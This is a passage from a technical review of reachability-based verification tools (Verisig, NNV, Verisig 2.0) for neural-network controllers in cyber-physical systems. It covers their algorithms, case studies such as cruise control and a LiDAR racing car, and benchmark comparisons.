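The model also needed a workaround because Flow\* accepts a cosine in a differential equation but not in a step-by-step update like the one for v. The group added a mode that computes the cosine by integration, which can introduce further error.

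### A quadrotor that imitates a planner's controller

In the other case study, a drone with four rotors follows a planned path between obstacles. This task is usually given to a model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of motion using a model of the drone. A network can imitate its choices with much less computation. An engineer can bound how far the drone strays by simulating the network against the hardest possible plan, but the bound holds only for the one starting state simulated. The group wanted a bound for a whole range of starting states.

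The model has six states, the drone's position and velocity in three dimensions relative to the plan. The controller sets pitch, roll and thrust. For this kind of plant, the best command is always at one of its limits, so each of the three commands has two possible values and the network chooses among eight combinations. The group trained it with an existing method that produces one network per time step and stops when two consecutive networks have similar errors. The last network becomes the controller.

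The drone had to stay within 0.32 metres of the plan in each coordinate, which keeps it clear of the obstacles on the course. The group divided the square of starting positions into 16 smaller squares, each 2.5 centimetres on a side, and Flow\* verified all of them, nine in less than half an hour each.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the longer run times to the eight discrete actions rather than to the extra states. When a set of states straddles the boundary between two actions, the tool has to follow both, so the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

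### "For all t ≥ 0" and the steps the proofs cover

Ivanov and colleagues define the verification problem for all times t ≥ 0, but neither case study covers unlimited time. This matters little for Mountain Car, because the task ends when the car reaches the goal, which the proofs show happens within 112 steps. In the preprint, they call this a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. In the published paper they call it "bounded liveness", which fits better because the proofs limit the number of steps.

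The quadrotor's requirement has no such natural end, but the proofs cover only 30 steps. They do not show whether the drone would stay within 0.32 metres of a longer plan. The group also does not report that the set of states returned inside its starting set, the condition that made the small loop safe forever.

### Run time and network depth

Both case studies used small networks. To test how the method scales, the group trained Mountain Car networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer, and measured how long Verisig took to bound each network's output for positions from −0.52 to −0.50 at zero velocity.

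For comparison, they implemented a method that Dutta and colleagues had suggested, based on mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. It cannot represent a sigmoid exactly, so they enclosed each one between piecewise-linear curves with about 100 pieces, which gave roughly the same precision as Flow\*. Each piece needs a variable that is either 0 or 1, so a network with ten layers of 128 neurons needs more than 100,000 such variables.

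Mixed-integer programming was faster for small networks and for wide networks with few layers. As the networks got deeper, its run time grew exponentially, while that of Verisig with Flow\* grew linearly, since each layer adds one more mode of the same kind. Mixed-integer programming was also less predictable. With 64 neurons per layer, it solved the nine-layer network much faster than the eight-layer one.

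The comparison supports conclusions only about single passes through a network. A closed-loop proof for Mountain Car covers about 100 consecutive passes, each starting from the set produced by the previous step. The group did not attempt such a proof for these larger networks, and the largest controller in its closed-loop proofs had 40 hidden neurons. It counted a network as trained if the network earned a reward of at least 90 in most test runs.

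### The condition on the weights

Ivanov and colleagues define the network's layers and then assume that training is over, so that "all parameters are known and fixed". In Verisig's model, each of the Mountain Car controller's 337 weights appears as a number in one of the jumps between modes, so changing a weight changes the system that the proof is about.

This affects the group's own suggestion for the starts between −0.60 and −0.59. Retraining might fix the behaviour there, but it would change weights that the controller uses from every starting position. The 12 existing proofs, which together took three hours to compute, would apply only to the old controller and would need to be rerun for the new one. The journal version replaces the integration of each sigmoid with a Taylor-model approximation, which makes verification roughly ten times faster, but keeps the condition in almost the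 same words.

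## NNV (from 2020): star sets carried through the network and the plant

Verisig rewrites the network as differential equations so that a tool for analysing the plant can analyse the network too. NNV, the Vanderbilt group's tool, leaves the network unchanged. It computes the set of possible commands layer by layer, then applies the plant's equations to that set. Tran, Yang and colleagues, who describe the tool in *NNV* (2020), wrote it as a Matlab toolbox partly because many engineers already design control systems in Matlab. The group had published the main algorithms the year before. These depend on star sets, which can keep the relation between state and command that is lost when each is stored as a separate range.

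### A star and three operations on it

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define a star as a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. Here c is the centre, V is a list of vectors v₁ to vₘ, and P is a condition on m variables α₁ to αₘ. The star contains all states

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

for which the variables satisfy P. The condition is a list of linear inequalities, Cα ≤ d, with a known matrix C and a known vector d. Stars of this kind can represent any bounded set with flat sides and no dents. For example, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) has its centre at the origin, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the condition that α₁ and α₂ both lie between −1 and 1.

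A ReLU network needs three operations on such a set.

Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The new star has the centre Wc + b and the vectors Wv₁ to Wvₘ, and it keeps the condition P. This works because W is known. An uncertain weight would multiply the uncertain α, and the result would no longer be linear.

**Intersection with a half-space.** A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, written Hx ≤ g. To keep only the part of the star inside it, NNV leaves c and V unchanged and adds the inequality (HV)α ≤ g − Hc to P.

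NNV applies the ReLUs one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, NNV cuts the star in two where the input is zero. It leaves the positive part unchanged. In the negative part, it sets that neuron's coordinate to zero, which is another affine map. If the neuron's input is the first coordinate of the square above, the right half remains a rectangle and the left half collapses to the line segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1).

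An earlier method from the same group used polyhedra, described by inequalities on the states themselves. Passing a polyhedron through a weight matrix requires computationally intensive conversions between two descriptions of the set, whereas a star needs only a matrix multiplication.

### Exact analysis: a union of stars

If the tool splits the star at every undecided neuron, the union of the resulting stars is exactly the set of outputs the network can produce. Each split can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can lead to as many as 2^N stars. The tool first uses linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) to find the range of each neuron's input, so that it can skip the split at any neuron whose input cannot change sign.

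The actual number of stars is usually far below the worst case. For one ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars. The stars are independent, so processor cores can handle them in parallel. On the same network, the exact method took 790 seconds with one core, somewhat longer than Reluplex, and 80 seconds with ten.

Exact analysis can also find every input that causes a violation, because each output star uses the same variables α as the input star. If an output star overlaps the unsafe region, the tool adds that region's inequalities to the star's condition and applies the tightened condition to the input star. This leaves only the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. For a property that the ACAS Xu network violates, 60 of the 421 stars overlapped the unsafe region, and the tool constructed the complete set of failing inputs in about a second. Random simulation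 can often find one such input quickly, but it cannot determine the complete set.

### One star, with a triangle for each undecided neuron

The approximate method never splits. Suppose the input x of an undecided neuron ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The tool introduces a new variable y for the neuron's output, with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

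On a graph of y against x, these inequalities enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU function, and its upper side is the straight line between the function's end points. Each undecided neuron adds one variable and three inequalities, so the description grows in proportion to the number of neurons. However, the triangle includes pairs of x and y that the neuron cannot produce.

NNV also offers a coarser method based on zonotopes, which encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle. This method is much faster because it can read off the range of each neuron without linear programming. In open-loop tests on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, Tran and colleagues proved one safety property for 29 networks and another for 32 with triangles, but for only 2 and 1 with zonotopes. (The published table lists these proofs under "UNSAT", which the paper defines as unsafe,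 but the paper's discussion makes clear that they are proofs of safety.)

### The small loop again

In the small loop from the first section, the initial set is x = 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1. This is a star with centre 0 and one basis vector, 0.5. One neuron takes x as input and the other takes −x. Both inputs can be positive or negative over this set, so exact analysis splits the star at a = 0.

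| Part of the star | First neuron | Second neuron | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 1 | 0.5a | 0 | −0.25a |
| a from −1 to 0 | 0 | −0.5a | −0.25a |

The plant multiplies the state by 1.2, which gives 0.6a, and adds the command. In both parts the next state is 0.35a, so the computed set equals the true one. The two stars now cover −0.35 to 0 and 0 to 0.35. Neither has zero in its interior, so no later step splits them.

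The approximate method gives the same bounds with one star. The largest next state comes from a = 1, where both neurons are at an end of their range and the triangles leave no slack. In the middle, at a = 0, the true next state is 0, but the triangles allow anything from −0.125 to 0.125. A parallelogram has the same slack everywhere, so its bounds are wider.

| Step | True bound on the size of x | Star, exact or with triangles | Parallelograms | x and u vary separately |
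|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.451 | 1.445 |

Even the parallelograms are enough to prove this loop safe, because they keep the variable a. Keeping the relation between state and command matters more here than describing each neuron precisely.

### From the command to the next state

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, give the general rule for a discrete linear plant,

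x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),

where A and B are known matrices. Let the current states form the star ⟨c, V, P⟩. The network turns it into several command stars in the same variables, and the j-th of these is ⟨cⱼ, Vⱼ, Pⱼ⟩. The corresponding next states are

⟨Ac + Bcⱼ, AV + BVⱼ, Pⱼ⟩.

The condition Pⱼ contains the inequalities in P plus those added by the splits. It therefore selects only the states for which the network issues that command, and the next set is exact.

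In a loop, however, the splits accumulate. A network with 100 neurons that runs 50 times evaluates 5,000 ReLUs, and any of them may cause a split. Tran and colleagues therefore offer an option that takes less computation by replacing all the stars after each step with the smallest box that contains them. Their algorithm still analyzes the network exactly, and only the box introduces error.

The box discards any relation between the state variables. This doesn't matter in a loop with one state, but with two states the error can be large. For example, if a plant rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, a square of states returns to its starting position after eight steps. If the tool encloses the rotated set in an upright box every time, the wrapping effect makes the box √2 times wider per step, so it is 16 times too wide after eight.

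### An emergency brake with two networks

The boxes caused little error in the group's main case study, an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and a network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the braking force. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the braking force and the car's speed into an acceleration. The acceleration therefore depends on the speed both directly and through the braking force. Methods that keep separate ranges for speed and braking force can pair a high speed with the braking force chosen for a low one. After two steps, their error was too large for the results to be useful.

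With stars and boxes, the error stayed almost zero for the first 45 of the 50 steps that the group compared and was small for the last five. The time saved grew with the number of steps.

| Steps | Exact stars | Stars with a box at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 163 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 50 | 831 seconds | 104 seconds |

The safety requirement was that the car always have enough time to avoid the obstacle by braking fully. For starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second, Tran and colleagues proved this for 60 steps, or 4 seconds. They argue that the proof only has to cover the time a full stop would take, which is about 2 seconds at that speed. But in a simulated run from a similar start, the network took about 8.5 seconds to stop the car. The proof therefore shows that full braking would still work at any point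 in the first 4 seconds, but not that the network itself stops the car in time.

The group also searched for the highest speed at which it could prove the system safe for 50 steps, raising the speed until the result became uncertain. That speed was 26 metres per second for starts 90 to 100 metres away, but only 4 metres per second for starts 10 to 20 metres away. By the group's formula, a full stop from 4 metres per second takes less than a metre. The brakes could handle much higher speeds at that distance, so the limit comes from the network's behaviour or from the analysis. The search alone does not show which, because it stops at the first uncertain result.

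### Nonlinear plants and what NNV can analyse

For nonlinear plants, NNV uses CORA, a reachability tool from Munich. CORA divides each control period into shorter steps. In each step, it replaces the plant's equations with linear ones and allows for the error this causes. The results are zonotopes, which are also stars, so NNV can pass the last one to the network as the input for the next control period.

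For nonlinear plants, the tool cannot compute the exact reachable set, and it is less certain to preserve the relation between state and command. Tran and colleagues claim that this relation is preserved for linear plants, where the state and command sets share the same variables. The 2019 description of the nonlinear method includes no step that carries these shared variables through CORA.

The 2020 version handled the following closed loops, all with feed-forward controllers, meaning networks without memory of earlier inputs.

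| | Exact analysis | Over-approximate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Linear | Linear or nonlinear |
| Time | Discrete | Discrete or continuous |
| Neurons | ReLU, or linear with a lower and upper limit | The same, plus sigmoid and tanh |
| Possible results | Safe or unsafe | Safe, unsafe or unknown |

An exact result for a discrete plant covers only the moments when the state is updated, so if the real system moves continuously, the proof leaves out what happens between updates.

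Verisig's case studies used sigmoid and tanh controllers, so the two tools at first complemented each other. In 2019 Tran and colleagues suggested their approach might be faster, because it took about five minutes on a cruise-control loop with a 100-neuron controller, while Verisig took an average of 28 minutes on a quadrotor with a 40-neuron controller. The plants and computers were different, so the times are weak evidence about which method is faster. Tran's group thought Dutta and colleagues' method was probably the fastest, since it had handled 500 neurons over 50 steps in 18 minutes.

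### How NNV reaches a verdict

NNV computes the reachable set and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe states. If they don't overlap, NNV returns "safe", whichever method the user chose. If they overlap and the analysis was exact, NNV returns "unsafe" and can construct the complete set of starting states that lead to a violation.

An overlap found by the approximate method may be due to over-approximation, so NNV searches for a real violation. In the cruise-control study, it simulated 1,000 runs from random starting states. If any run violates the requirement, NNV returns "unsafe". Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

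Rare failures, like some of the ACAS Xu collisions described earlier, are therefore likely to be reported as "unknown". For a nonlinear plant, an "unsafe" verdict also depends on the accuracy of the numerical simulation, whereas a "safe" verdict depends only on the set computation.

### The cruise-control study of 2020

Tran and colleagues demonstrated NNV on a cruise controller with the same network size, control period, distance requirement and 5-second horizon as the competition problem described earlier. The network uses ReLU neurons, and the car ahead brakes with a commanded acceleration of −5 metres per second squared.

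The following car starts at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, with a gap of 59 to 62 metres. The required distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 times that speed, or 52 to 52.7 metres, so the gap exceeds it by 6.3 to 10 metres.

The group used two models of the plant. In the nonlinear one, the acceleration γ of each car follows

dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − μv²,

where a is the commanded acceleration, v is the speed and μ = 0.0001 is a friction coefficient. The linear model sets μ to zero and updates the state every 0.1 seconds. The group ran the approximate method for six ranges of the lead car's initial speed.

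| Initial speed of the lead car (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (seconds) | Nonlinear plant | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 | Safe | 9.60 | Unsafe | 346.62 |
| 28 to 29 | Safe | 9.45 | Unsafe | 277.50 |
| 27 to 28 | Safe | 9.82 | Unsafe | 289.70 |
| 26 to 27 | Unsafe | 17.80 | Unsafe | 315.60 |
| 25 to 26 | Unsafe | 19.24 | Unsafe | 305.56 |
| 24 to 25 | Unsafe | 18.12 | Unsafe | 372.00 |

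With the linear plant, the loop was safe when the lead car started at 27 metres per second or more, and every lower range of starting speeds contained a violation. The gap closes sooner when the lead car is slower, so one would expect this pattern. With friction, all six ranges were unsafe.

Tran and colleagues call the second result surprising. They explain that they had trained the network with the linear model, and that adding even a little friction made it much less safe. They warn more generally that engineers often train controllers on simulated data, and a simulation never matches the real system exactly, so a controller that is safe in the model may be unsafe on the road.

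The warning is reasonable, but friction this small has little direct effect. At 30.5 metres per second it lowers a car's acceleration by less than 0.05 metres per second squared, which changes the car's position by less than 0.6 metres in 5 seconds. If the commands stayed the same, the safety margin could shrink by no more than that, because friction on the following car increases the margin. So either the linear loop came within 0.6 metres of a violation, or slightly different measurements led the network to produce noticeably different commands, or the two experiments differed in some other way. The first explanation seems unlikely for lead cars starting at 29 to 30 metres per second, since the linear loop failed only below 27. The paper does not investigate which explanation is right.

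The group's 2019 study also shows that friction alone need not make a controller unsafe. Tran and colleagues used the same nonlinear equations and a network of the same size, and proved the loop safe for all ten ranges of starting position they tried. But the situation was much easier, because the lead car braked at −2 instead of −5 and started out faster than the car behind, and the gap was at least 79 metres.

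In that study the group also compared four networks with 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers of 20 neurons.

| Hidden layers | Ranges proved safe (of 10) | Ranges left uncertain | Time per range (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 210 to 265 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 289 to 360 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 393 to 598 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 1,762 to 3,852 |

Random simulations found no violation in any of the uncertain ranges, so the two deepest networks may be as safe as the others and only harder to analyse. But 1,000 simulations, or even a million, could not prove that.

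### NNV 2.0

*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presented the second version of the tool, which was mainly intended to support more kinds of network. These include recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, and segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. It also supports neural ordinary differential equations, in which a trained network gives the rate of change of a quantity and the output is the solution of the resulting equation.

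Closed loops received less attention. The project page, verivital's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, lists seven papers from 2021 to 2023 as the basis for NNV's methods or as applications of them. Five are about particular kinds of network or input, one presents NNV 2.0, and one evaluates verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance. The closed-loop examples in the tutorial are an inverted pendulum, a cruise controller and the emergency braking system. The braking system contains several networks, so its verification script needs a custom control loop. In June 2024 the page still listed the 2023 version as the latest.

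## A racing car and Verisig 2.0 (2020–2021)

The controllers in the Verisig and NNV studies described so far take a few exact numbers as input, such as a position and a speed. Sensors on real vehicles return hundreds of numbers, some of them wrong. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) applied Verisig to a one-tenth-scale racing car steered by a neural network that takes input from such a sensor. They then tested the controllers by driving the car down a real hallway.

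### The car and its LiDAR

The sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many laser rays. The car drives through hallways joined by 90-degree right turns. Ten times a second, the network reads the distances and outputs a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle stays constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

The proof needs a model of the motion and a model of the sensor. For the motion, the group used a standard model for cars with front steering, which tracks position, speed v and heading θ. The heading changes according to

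dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ,

where δ is the steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. The full model also includes sideways slip. The group set it to zero because most tools for hybrid systems cannot handle the arctangent in its formula, and because it is small at low speeds.

The sensor model assumes flat walls. If a wall is at distance d and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the sensor should read d/cos φ. Readings from rays almost parallel to a wall are therefore very sensitive to the car's heading. With the wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by less than a millimetre for a perpendicular ray and by about 25 centimetres for a ray at φ = 75°.

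Near a corner, a ray could hit any of up to four walls, each with its own formula. If the set of possible car positions allows a ray to hit two different walls, the tool has to follow both cases separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, so the group gave its networks only 21, 41 or 61.

### Training and verifying sixteen controllers

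The group trained the controllers by reinforcement learning, using DDPG and TD3. Both algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. TD3 uses two critics to make training more stable. The car earned 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for crashing. Outside turns, it also lost 0.05δ² points, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify.

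Each controller had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons. The group trained twelve controllers with 21 rays, three for each combination of algorithm and layer size, and four TD3 controllers with 41 or 61 rays.

The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway. Verisig had to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the turn and get about halfway down the next hallway. The group cut the strip into sections 0.5 centimetres wide and tried narrower sections when a proof failed.

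| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Rays | Controllers verified | Section width | Average time per section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 hours |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | | |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 98 of 100 sections | 0.2 cm | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | | |
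| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | | |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that Verisig can handle about 40 rays. This is a slight overstatement, because two sections of the 41-ray problem were still running after 24 hours, which leaves gaps in the strip. All the complete proofs are for controllers with 21 rays, about 2 percent of a full scan. Each verified DDPG controller required 100 sections and nearly five days of processor time in total, though the group could run the sections in parallel.

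Analyzing the network took only 5 to 12 percent of the verification time. The rest went to the models of the car and, above all, the LiDAR. Two of the 128-neuron TD3 controllers took less time to verify on average than the 64-neuron ones. The group suggests that a large network that responds smoothly can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

### The verified controllers on the real car

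The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each of the twelve 21-ray controllers drove ten 7-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre clearance in the proof.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
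| 2 verified, DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 unverified, DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 verified, TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 unverified, TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One of the verified DDPG controllers crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. When a shiny surface reflects a ray away, the LiDAR detects nothing in that direction, so a wall can look like an opening. The sensor model does not include such readings, so the proof does not cover them. In simulation, when the group removed five rays at random near the turn, this controller was safe in 24 percent of runs, while one of the TD3 controllers was safe in 83 percent.

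In the covered hallway, verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs and unverified ones in 45 of 50, about 90 percent for both. These results don't support the claim by Ivanov and colleagues that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour there. The unverified controllers may simply have been harder to analyse. The group attributes the crashes in this hallway to LiDAR faults that it could not eliminate.

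The width of the sections may be more informative. Each of the five controllers that Verisig could verify in 0.5-centimetre sections was safe in nine of ten runs in the unmodified hallway. Of the two that needed narrower sections, one was safe in no runs and the other in two. The group takes the need for narrow sections as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs. However, the five were all trained with TD3 and the two with DDPG, so the difference could come from the training.

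The crashes do not contradict the proofs. Verisig proved that the controllers steer safely when every ray returns the distance to a wall, and in the real hallway some rays did not. Modeling the faults would make the proof more relevant, but the proof would then require a controller that tolerates them, and the group could not train one with either algorithm.

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues returned to the problem with the scans recorded in those runs. They trained a classifier to predict which rays a surface will reflect at each position of the car, and set those rays to the maximum range in the model. They also added a denoiser trained to turn faulty scans into ideal ones, and used Verisig to prove that the car with the denoiser is safe under the modelled faults. The result depends on how well the classifier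 learned the faults of that hallway.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, do not model the faults. They use recorded runs to compute bounds on the perception error that hold throughout a new run with a chosen probability. The bounds differ between regions of the state space because the error depends on where the car is and how it is moving. Reachability analysis then uses these bounds, so the final guarantee is also probabilistic and applies to runs drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. In their car study, a conventional controller steered the car, and the network only interpreted the LiDAR data.

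### One layer as a Taylor model

The racing car also showed how slow the original method was. To compute a neuron's output, Flow\* had to integrate a differential equation over one unit of artificial time. It had to enclose the whole path, although only the end point matters, and errors along the way carried into the result. In the journal version, Ivanov and colleagues replace this integration with a polynomial, which they can write down directly because the sigmoid is a known function.

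The neuron used earlier as an example, with an input x between 1 and 2, shows how this works. The tool first finds the middle of the input range, 1.5, and writes h = x − 1.5. It then approximates the sigmoid around that point by a Taylor series, here of second order:

σ(x) ≈ 0.8176 + 0.1491h − 0.0474h².

Taylor's theorem then bounds the error by the largest size of the third derivative on the range, times |h|³/6. Between 1 and 2, the sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds 0.039 in size, and |h| is at most 0.5, so the error is at most about 0.0008.

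Finally, the tool substitutes the input's own formula. Suppose the input depends on the starting state through x = 1.5 + 0.5a, where a lies between −1 and 1. Then h = 0.5a, and the neuron's output is

0.8176 + 0.0746a − 0.0118a² ± 0.0008.

The output is still a function of the starting state, up to a remainder of 0.0008, whereas a plain interval would give only the bounds 0.731 and 0.881. The tool does the same for every neuron in the layer, forms the weighted sums for the next layer and repeats the process. The last layer gives the command as a Taylor model in the same variables as the plant's state. The tool handles tanh in the same way, using tanh's own derivatives.

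This made verification much faster. Most sections of Mountain Car took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes, and sections of a cruise-control problem took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. Each section of the racing car problem took less than an hour, where some had taken more than a day with the original method. The gain on the quadrotor was smaller because the plant accounts for more of the computation there.

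The group also compared the new method with NNV on the cruise-control problem, tuning both tools to take roughly similar times. At the end of the 5 seconds, NNV's sets were two to three times as large as Verisig's, although Verisig took 50 to 100 percent longer to run. Ivanov and colleagues think this is probably because NNV switches between one kind of set for the network and another for the plant, while Verisig uses the same Taylor models for both.

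### Why the remainder grows

The remainder in the example came only from approximating the sigmoid. In deeper layers, the inputs already have remainders. Suppose the input above were 1.5 + 0.5a ± 0.01. The linear term of the polynomial turns the extra 0.01 into 0.0015, the quadratic term adds 0.0005, and the approximation error is now about 0.0009. Together they give the output a remainder of about 0.003.

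One sigmoid neuron therefore makes the remainder smaller here. But if a neuron in the next layer adds 20 such outputs with weights of 1, its input has a remainder of nearly 0.06, about six times the remainder in the previous layer's input. Some of the 20 errors may cancel, but the tool stores only an interval for each, so it has to add their worst cases.

The quadratic term adds another source of error. It multiplies the remainder by the range of the polynomial, and the tool computes that range with interval analysis, which encloses the inputs in a box. This causes the wrapping effect when the inputs vary together. For example, let x₁ = r + s and x₂ = r − s, with r between −1 and 1 and s between −0.1 and 0.1. The points form a thin diagonal strip, but the smallest upright box around it has about six times its area.

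### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping

*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, uses two techniques from the analysis of differential equations and hybrid systems to slow this growth.

Preconditioning rotates the axes to fit the set. In the strip example, axes turned by 45 degrees line up with r and s, and the box then fits exactly. Verisig 2.0 looks for such axes in each layer, after forming the weighted sums. It splits the vector of Taylor models into constants c, linear terms with a coefficient matrix M, higher-order terms N and a remainder I. It then factors the matrix as

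M = QR,

where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. For the strip, Q is the turn by 45 degrees. The linear terms are a good guide to the direction of the set because the tool scales every variable to lie between −1 and 1, where higher powers are smaller.

The Taylor models then become a composition of two parts. The outer part consists of Q and c and has no remainder, while the inner part contains R and rotated versions of N and I. The tool applies the sigmoid's polynomial to the outer part, substitutes the inner part back in, and moves to the next layer. Because each neuron's polynomial depends only on the previous layer's values, different processor cores can handle different neurons.

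Shrink wrapping deals with remainders that still grow large. Suppose a smooth network gives the command −0.5x in the small loop from the first section, and the tool has computed the state as 0.35a ± 0.01. In the next step, the tool computes the polynomial part exactly, as 1.2 × 0.35a − 0.5 × 0.35a = 0.245a. But it adds the remainders from the plant and the command as if they were unrelated, which gives 0.012 + 0.005 = 0.017. The remainder therefore grows by a factor of 1.7 per step, and after nine steps it alone exceeds the safety limit of 1.

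With shrink wrapping, the tool replaces 0.35a ± 0.01 with 0.36b, where b is a new variable between −1 and 1. This set contains the old one and has no remainder. The next state is 0.252b, so the set shrinks by 30 percent per step, as it should.

With several state variables, the new set is a box, which discards the relations between the states, as NNV's boxes do. Verisig 2.0 therefore switches to the new set only when the remainder is larger than one millionth and also larger than 1 percent of the total range. The standard version of the technique keeps more of the polynomial's shape, but the box was just as precise in the group's initial experiments.

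### Verisig 2.0 against three other tools

The group compared the new tool with Verisig, NNV and ReachNN\*, which samples the network's outputs and fits polynomials to them. B1 to B5 are small plants with two or three states, and Tora is the cart with a rotating weight. Times are in seconds, "unknown" means the error was too large for a proof, and a dash means the tool could not handle the model.

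| Problem | Hidden layers × neurons | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig | ReachNN\* | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, tanh | 2 × 20 | 38 | 48 | crashed | unknown | unknown |
| B1, sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 40 | 49 | unknown | 69 | unknown |
| B2, tanh | 2 × 20 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| B2, sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 32 | unknown |
| B3, tanh | 2 × 20 | 32 | 43 | 98 | 128 | unknown |
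| B3, sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 36 | 47 | 98 | 130 | unknown |
| B4, tanh | 2 × 20 | 9 | 11 | 23 | 20 | crashed |
| B4, sigmoid | 2 × 20 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 20 | crashed |
| B5, tanh | 3 × 100 | 48 | 168 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| B5, sigmoid | 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 | unknown |
| Tora, tanh | 3 × 20 | 43 | 70 | 134 | 2,524 | unknown |
| Tora, sigmoid | 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 | unknown |
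| Cruise control, tanh | 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | unknown | crashed | unknown |
| Mountain Car, sigmoid | 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | – | – |
| Mountain Car, sigmoid | 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | unknown | – | – |
| Quadrotor, tanh | 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 | – | – |
| Racing car, tanh | 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | – | – |

Verisig 2.0 proved 16 of the 17 properties, while Verisig proved 11. ReachNN\* proved 9 of the 13 it could attempt, and NNV proved none. The gain in precision is clearest on cruise control and the larger Mountain Car network, where only Verisig 2.0 found a proof.

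The group highlights that Verisig 2.0 was 21 times faster than Verisig on one problem and 268 times faster than ReachNN\* on another. For these figures, Verisig 2.0 ran on 40 cores, Verisig on one core and ReachNN\* on a graphics processor. On a single core, Verisig 2.0's speed-ups on those problems fall to 5 and 161 times, and it took about half as long as Verisig on most problems that both solved. Extra cores barely helped on the racing car, where the network accounts for little of the computation.

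The racing-car row covers 5 millimetres of the 20-centimetre starting strip. The 14 hours it lists for the older Verisig are hard to reconcile with the journal version, which reports less than an hour for sections of that width. The later problem, as printed, adds a small range of initial speeds, which may explain part of the difference.

These results are weak evidence of NNV's performance in general. Ivanov and colleagues point out that NNV is designed mainly for ReLU networks, and every controller here used sigmoid or tanh.

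### Fixed weights, and Verisig since 2021

Verisig 2.0 still assumes that the network's weights are fixed. It treats the weights and biases as values "identified during training", and they appear as constants in every layer's polynomials. The racing-car controllers did not learn on the track. Geng and colleagues likewise assume a "known and fixed" controller.

PRECISE (2019), the University of Pennsylvania centre where the group worked, announced Verisig's first public release, version 0.9. The release was part of Assured Autonomy, the DARPA programme that also helped fund NNV.

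Other groups have since built tools on Taylor models too. One of these, POLAR-Express, was the most efficient and most precise of seven tools in a comparison by its developers, Wang and colleagues.

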